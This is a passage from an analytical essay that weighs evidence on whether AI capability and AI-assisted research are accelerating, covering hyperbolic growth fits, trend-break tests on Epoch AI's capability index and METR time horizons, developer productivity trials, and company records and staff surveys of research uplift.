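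With thresholds bootstrapped from the artificial series, there is no significant signature in either S&P 500 dataset, one of which is the daily prices from before the 1987 crash. Gold's signature is borderline, with a p-value of 0.058.

Lin and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of only 0.2% in 2014, using a variant of the model and simulated prices with changing volatility. Grobys argues that their simulations were too unlike real markets. The difference in procedure could also matter, because Lin and colleagues counted a signature only when the fitted values fell within set limits, while Grobys forced every fit to stay inside them. His result is therefore strong evidence against the common procedure but not against every use of the model.

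### Super-exponential trends in computing

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) applied a more careful method to data storage, data transmission and computing speed, measuring each by both performance and cost. Five of the six series began in the 19th century and covered several technologies, such as mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

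They fitted a family of curves whose shape depends on one value, λ. Growth is exponential when λ is 0 and hyperbolic when λ is negative. They also allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next, which a simple trend line ignores. In all six series λ was significantly below 0, so they rejected exponential growth. Their estimates of when the curves would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

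Rejecting exponential growth did not establish hyperbolic growth. Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with a single change from slower to faster exponential growth, and with a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The single change scored best in five of the six series on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose a winner. All three curves stayed close together over the historical data and diverged widely when extended beyond them. A century of data was not enough to distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-time speed-up, which the economist William Nordhaus had placed around the Second World War.

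Nagy and colleagues included a machine only if it beat all earlier ones, which may also have contributed to their result. If several technologies each improve at their own constant percentage rate, the record can pass from one to another only when the newcomer is improving faster. The record's growth rate therefore rises at every handover and never falls, so the series looks super-exponential even without feedback. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive their family of curves, including the hyperbola, from the statistics of record-breaking innovations, which doesn't require feedback either.

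Later descriptions of computing do not show doubling times continuing to shorten. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) and *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's blog post about computing since the 19th century, both treat long-term improvement as exponential. Neither repeats the statistical test, so they are weak evidence that the acceleration ended. They do show how easily people can see a series as exponential when a formal test found that its doubling times were shortening.

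### How S-curves imitate hyperbolas

Most technologies follow an *S-curve*. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. The percentage growth rate of a standard S-curve falls from the start, but when the curve is added to an older trend, the total can look super-exponential.

Suppose an old technology contributes a constant 10 units of capability. A new one starts at 1 unit, almost doubles each year at first, and can never exceed 1,000. The last column of the table gives the critical date of a hyperbola drawn through that year's total and the previous year's.

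| Year | Total capability | Growth over the year | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9% | Year 12.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 17% | Year 8.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 28% | Year 6.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 44% | Year 6.3 |
| 5 | 41 | 59% | Year 6.7 |
| 6 | 70 | 71% | Year 7.4 |
| 7 | 124 | 76% | Year 8.3 |
| 8 | 214 | 73% | Year 9.4 |
| 10 | 516 | 48% | Year 12.1 |

By year 5, an analyst would have seen growth rise every year and three successive estimates agree on a critical date around the middle of year 6. Growth rises because the fast-growing part makes up more of the total, and later falls because the new technology nears its limit. The example contains no feedback. A new training method for AI could produce the same pattern in a capability index.

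A succession of S-curves can sustain growth for much longer. If each new technology multiplies capability by the same factor and arrives after the same interval, long-term growth is exponential. If the intervals shrink or the factors increase, it is super-exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses such a succession to argue that technology as a whole will keep accelerating even as each part levels off. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* uses the same idea to explain steady exponential growth. We cannot tell from past S-curves which view is right, because the outcome depends on when the next technology arrives.

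### What defenders of the curves reply

Johansen and Sornette argue that friction and physical limits smooth out every real singularity, so their critical date marks a change of regime rather than an infinite population. On this view, the slowdown in population growth after 1970 is a sign that the change has begun. They note that the slowdown started about 80 years before the critical date, a gap of only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied.

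Roodman adds that accelerating growth follows from standard economics once technology can respond to investment. In one example, an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output, and doubles its technology, which doubles output again. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next period, which triples every input and raises output ninefold. Delays in adopting new ideas would keep output from reaching infinity, but it could still become enormous. In another of Roodman's simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse.

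These replies describe the mechanism fairly, since larger populations probably did produce more ideas, and more ideas did support larger populations, until families began to have fewer children. But the replies make the forecasts hard to test. If acceleration supports the theory and a slowdown shows that the limit has arrived, almost any data will fit. A critical date is also of little practical use if the change of regime can begin 80 years earlier. A forecaster could make the theory testable by naming the limit in advance and predicting how long before the critical date growth will begin to slow.

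## Breaks in the trend of AI capability

A trend break is a date at which the slope of a series changes. Testing for one is less ambitious than fitting a hyperbola, because the analyst asks only whether progress got faster, without predicting where it will end. But the test needs a measure that stays informative for years, and most AI benchmarks don't. Models score near 100% on many of them within a year or two, after which the scores can't distinguish a good model from a much better one.

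### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining many benchmarks together, and Epoch AI developed its Capabilities Index from their method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from very low to very high over a smaller range of capability.

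The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is two units above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is three units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four units more difficult than the easy one. If model C is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which makes it three units more capable than model A.

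Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that jointly best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and unit size of the capability scale are arbitrary. On the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the original paper is about 24 points on the index.

### Testing for a break

To look for a break, an analyst fits a straight line to the capability of the best models over time, then a line that bends at whichever date reduces the errors most. The bent line has two extra adjustable values, the date and the second slope, so it always fits at least as well, and the analyst needs a stricter test than a better fit. One common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises each extra value. With 20 models, the bent line has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 26% to be chosen under this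 criterion.

Ho and colleagues use a simpler rule. They raise an alarm if the slope after the break is at least twice the slope before it. In their simulations, this rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months under moderate noise. That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The pace doubles overnight and stays doubled, and every new model benefits.
- Developers release about 60 models a year, and each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks.
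- Benchmarks get harder at a steady rate, and a single number describes each model's capability.
- Models scatter around the trend by about 0.05 units, or 1.2 points on the public index.

The amount of data is realistic, since the real models averaged about seven benchmarks each. Noise affects detection time most. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

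The rule also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one history in ten contained a real doubling and the rule caught all of them, more than three quarters of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule to flag periods for further investigation, and suggest that established time-series methods might do better.

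Three months is probably optimistic for real data. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so three months at double the pace would put it only 3.5 points above the old trend. The 90% interval for one leading model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either side of its score.

Feedback would also be harder to detect than a sudden doubling. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more continuous and need other methods to detect. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, the pace of software progress takes more than two years to double.

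### The break in April 2024

On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below their threshold. Epoch AI later extended the series back to December 2021 and found an increase from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

The size of the break depends partly on old models with very uncertain scores. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023 to their series, the acceleration fell to about 1.7 times and moved to the middle of the year. Google's GLaM, one of the earliest models in Epoch AI's extended series, scores 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. If the early models' true scores were lower, progress before the break was faster and the break is smaller. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

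### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time people need. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed, and fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

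The first three doubling times below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The last comes from METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 |
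| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.7 |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 3.3 |

At face value, these figures show super-exponential growth, but METR changed its tasks before the last estimate, and the other estimates for 2024 and 2025 each rest on only a few models. Epoch AI fitted a single break to the older series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months after the break in its own index.

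The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months.

Errors in the human completion times have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and tasks whose length METR had to guess. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast the horizons double.

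An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest workers, for example, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an average worker, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

### Four measures compared

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential and a hyperbola. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added another observation and repeated this. Testing predictions this way guards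 against favoring flexible curves that fit the past well but forecast badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in three other ways, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

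But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data cannot show whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a century of computing data.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The acceleration may therefore be limited to such tasks. A simpler possibility is that the test missed a real break, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

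### Why a real break need not mean feedback

AI did too little AI research in April 2024 to be a likely cause of the break. New training methods are a better explanation. Within a few months, developers introduced reasoning models, expanded reinforcement learning and began using more computing power when models answer questions. Epoch AI does not try to separate the effects of these changes.

Reasoning models alone do not explain the timing of the break very well. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the break, and Epoch AI's scores suggest that non-reasoning models had already begun improving faster. The best non-reasoning model gained only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points by February 2025. The first gain is uncertain because the interval for GPT-4's score is nine points wide. Still, reinforcement learning or better training data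 could have improved both kinds of model.

Using trend breaks to detect feedback therefore risks false alarms. An alarm set at a 50% acceleration would have gone off in 2024, probably without any feedback.

The trend after a break is more informative than the break itself. After a single change of method, the trend should become straight again, but self-sustaining feedback should keep bending it upwards. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose in a straight line after September 2024, at 14 points a year. If we use only the first and last scores in each period, the pace was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

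This is evidence against strong feedback over those 21 months, but it does not rule out weaker feedback. If the index had followed the example with *r* = 1.2, Fable 5 would have scored only about three points higher, which is within the score's margin of error.

### Whether the scale creates the bend

A bend in a chart can also come from the choice of scale. Rescaling the capability scores can turn a straight line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line, without changing how the models rank.

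Time horizons are a good example. Suppose that in each hour of work, a model has a fixed chance of making a mistake it can't recover from, and that each new model lowers that chance by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 2nd | 7.5% | 8.9 hours |
| 3rd | 5% | 13.5 hours |
| 4th | 2.5% | 27.4 hours |
| 5th | 0% | infinite |

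Reliability improves at a constant rate, yet the time horizon grows hyperbolically. Neither is the true measure of capability. The time horizon has a natural unit, but ten extra hours need not be equally important everywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI replies that its index is linear by design, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that the absolute numbers mean nothing and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index, but says that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

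That is true only if the logistic curve is the right one for every benchmark, which the data do not show. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. Each choice of curve gives slightly different spacing between models.

**Benchmarks chosen to suit the models.** Researchers design new benchmarks to test what current models are starting to do. Suppose coding ability rises by two units a year and all other abilities rise by one. An index that is 20% coding then rises by 1.2 units a year. If new benchmarks increase coding's share to 60%, the index rises by 1.6 units a year, although no ability is improving faster than before.

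The timing makes this a serious concern for the 2024 break. In Ho and colleagues' benchmark lists, 22 of the 39 entries came out in April 2024 or later, and the rest came out in November 2023 or earlier. Many of the newer benchmarks test coding, mathematics or work as an agent. This does not prove that they caused the break, because analysts can run older models on newer benchmarks and a single fit covers all the results. But few older models were run on many of the newer benchmarks.

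Two checks by Ho and colleagues offer some reassurance. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the overall pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about two and a half months' progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, they didn't run either check on the bend itself, and randomly dropping benchmarks can't remove a bias that most of the new ones share.

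The agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons is also weaker support than it seems. Both use logistic curves and join easier tests to harder ones, and much of the harder material is in coding. These similarities could make both trends bend at about the same time.

A single index of AI capability can hide a speed-up in one ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This could show which ability sped up, but the estimates are less stable. Four of ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the estimated dates at which models match people by a few months to several years.

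A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite capability level, and the analyst has to treat it as a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, treating 100% as 99% places a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% places the model 6.9 units above. Epoch AI recently adopted a Bayesian method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the value substituted for 100% affects the new index.

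METR's tasks had the same problem in early 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction already seemed much too low. But few tasks were long enough to challenge the new model, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress. In November, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original prediction, although METR had used different tasks.

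METR responded to saturation by adding much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models did worse on some of the open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes tasks with checkable answers and may not apply to choosing research directions, which a fully automated loop would also have to do.

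### Naam's sceptical reading

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI already helps to improve AI but that the trends show no sign of runaway acceleration. In Naam's view, keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

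The straight line in Epoch AI's index up to June 2026 supports the first part of this argument more than it supports the estimate of the loop's strength. Progress at a constant pace could mean that AI contributes almost nothing, or that it contributes a lot but ideas are getting harder to find just as quickly. An analyst also needs data on chips, staff and AI labour to tell these two cases apart.

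Naam's gap is also much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's reported productivity gains, which fell short of the threshold by less than a factor of two. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

Evidence published since the essay points to faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a later break, in late 2025, on the company's internal version of the index. On the public index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending that trend from Fable 5's score in June would have given about 168.

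Six points is a large gap, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier pace. But one or two models above the trend line could reflect an acceleration, a single jump or scatter. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method at about the same time, so an analyst would have to recalculate the older scores with the new method before testing for another break.

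## Trials, surveys and company records of AI speeding up research

Trend breaks don't show whether AI caused a speed-up. Estimates of labour uplift address that question more directly, but they range from below 1, meaning that AI slowed people down, to 13. Some of that spread is due to newer models, and much of the rest is due to the methods measuring different things.

### METR's developer trials

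*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, from an open-source project they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a reviewer's comments.

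The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so nobody could make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, work took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%. The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a reason to doubt any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

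The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools are long out of date. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. They wrote that AI might well help in other settings, or in the same one later.

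In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than these figures because the trial lacked the work that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

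Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. AI would save 23% of the developer's time overall. If the developer withholds the four tasks that benefit most, the trial finds a saving of 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

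Time also became harder to measure, because developers who run agents often work on something else while they wait, and it isn't clear how many hours belong to which task. METR calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join.

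Time savings can also be estimated from records of people working with AI, without asking anyone to give it up. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analyst compared that with the time the staff spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only work that people chose to do with the agent, and they depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

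### What company records count

AI companies have far more data on their own research than any outside trial could collect. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own research, and the fifth comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). "Merged" code is code engineers have accepted into the company's main codebase.

| Record | Date | Result | What it leaves out |
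|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% | The value of the code, and the time people spend directing and checking Claude |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer per day | April–June 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | April 2026 | 52-fold speed-up | Choosing what to work on |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% | How much faster the work gets done |
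| Running time of OpenAI's research agents | August 2026 | 3.1 workdays per human workday | What the agents achieve |
| OpenAI's self-improvement index | July 2026 | 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The effect on OpenAI's actual research |

Claude could write nearly 100% of the code with little gain in productivity. If an engineer used to write code for two hours a day and now spends an hour and a half instructing Claude and checking its work, Claude writes all the code but the engineer saves only half an hour. Redwood Research has argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

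Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the same problem in records from 22,000 developers at many companies. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code submission grew several times faster than the gains did.

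Some of the extra code is valuable but would never have been written without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes made Anthropic's system more reliable but didn't free up four years for research, since the company would probably not have had an engineer spend that time on them.

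In Anthropic's training-speed test, each new model gets the same code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold eleven months later. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows very fast progress on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

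Anthropic has also tried to test models' research judgement. It found 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

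IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. To get this estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. On this scale, AI at least collaborates on over 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

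Anthropic's models are therefore grading their own contribution. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor such figures.

Even an accurate figure for the share of work that Claude leads would not be enough to calculate labour uplift. Suppose that work used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none. If everything else took as long as before, staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for everything else, they would finish it 2.7 times as fast.

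**OpenAI's agents.** OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures the time that agents spend running, though *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as days of research output. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had grown significantly.

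According to OpenAI's November update, AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

**OpenAI's self-improvement index** covers tasks such as debugging research systems, speeding up programs for AI chips, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, about 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, points out that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula, so the score can't be read as a pass rate or as progress towards a self-sustaining loop.

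In December 2026, Yi and Gosai presented a public test of similar skills in *Introducing RSI Bench*. They gave agents 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score, and measured how much of the gap between the two the agents closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% on average, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. These percentages don't compare agents with people, because the best possible score on some tasks is an error of zero, which a human expert might not get close to either.

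### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can cover all of a researcher's work, including parts that trials and code counts miss. Anthropic has published staff estimates of productivity gains with several of its models. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or double the output, according to a discussion of Redwood Research's post on the subject. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

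Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up are much lower. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. These statements are consistent with the poll, because staff who work faster still have to wait for computing power and experiments.

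Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure. In April, its low-confidence guess was a labour uplift of about 1.55, and it suspected that well-informed Anthropic staff would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. It also objects that Anthropic didn't make clear what "four times" meant. The phrase could mean that without AI, staff would have to work four times as fast to get as much done, which is labour uplift, or that the company would need four times as many people, which is a weaker claim because extra people are less useful than faster ones, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long.

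The last of these can be far higher than labour uplift. Suppose a researcher using AI spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on core work that would have taken 45 hours without it, and the other ten on dashboards and small tools that would have taken 115. The researcher can truthfully report a fourfold speed-up, since all this work would have taken 160 hours without AI. But if the dashboards and tools are worth only as much as ten hours of unassisted core work, the week's output is worth 55 such hours, and labour uplift is about 1.4. Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this problem by specifying projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but those projects could still include extra tasks of this kind.

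METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

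These answers could be too high for the same reason the developers' estimates were in 2025. METR knows of no other study comparing a survey with an experiment on the same people, and it can't tell how far that error carries over to better tools and more experienced users. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Companies can also use weak surveys to reassure people about risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as part of its argument that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research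 before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Small surveys give imprecise estimates. According to a note by METR (2026), 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who held this view could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

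### From code output to labour uplift

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's eightfold code output probably does imply a labour uplift above two, even though coding is only part of research. Others at METR disagree. The simplest version of the argument treats research output as a product of code and everything else:

research output = code^*b* × other work^(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*b*. Kwa takes *b* to be one half, which gives an uplift of about 2.8.

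This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values, assuming researchers divide their time most productively.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
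| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have as much as they can use and spend less time on it. Producing eight times as much code would then take an enormous speed-up in coding, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The agreement is partly luck, because the two effects happen to cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

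The result is much more sensitive to *b*, which Kwa holds fixed. By the same formula, the uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. It exceeds two only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

Kwa's main worry is that a line of code is now worth less than before. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, this increase gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code that barely matters, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

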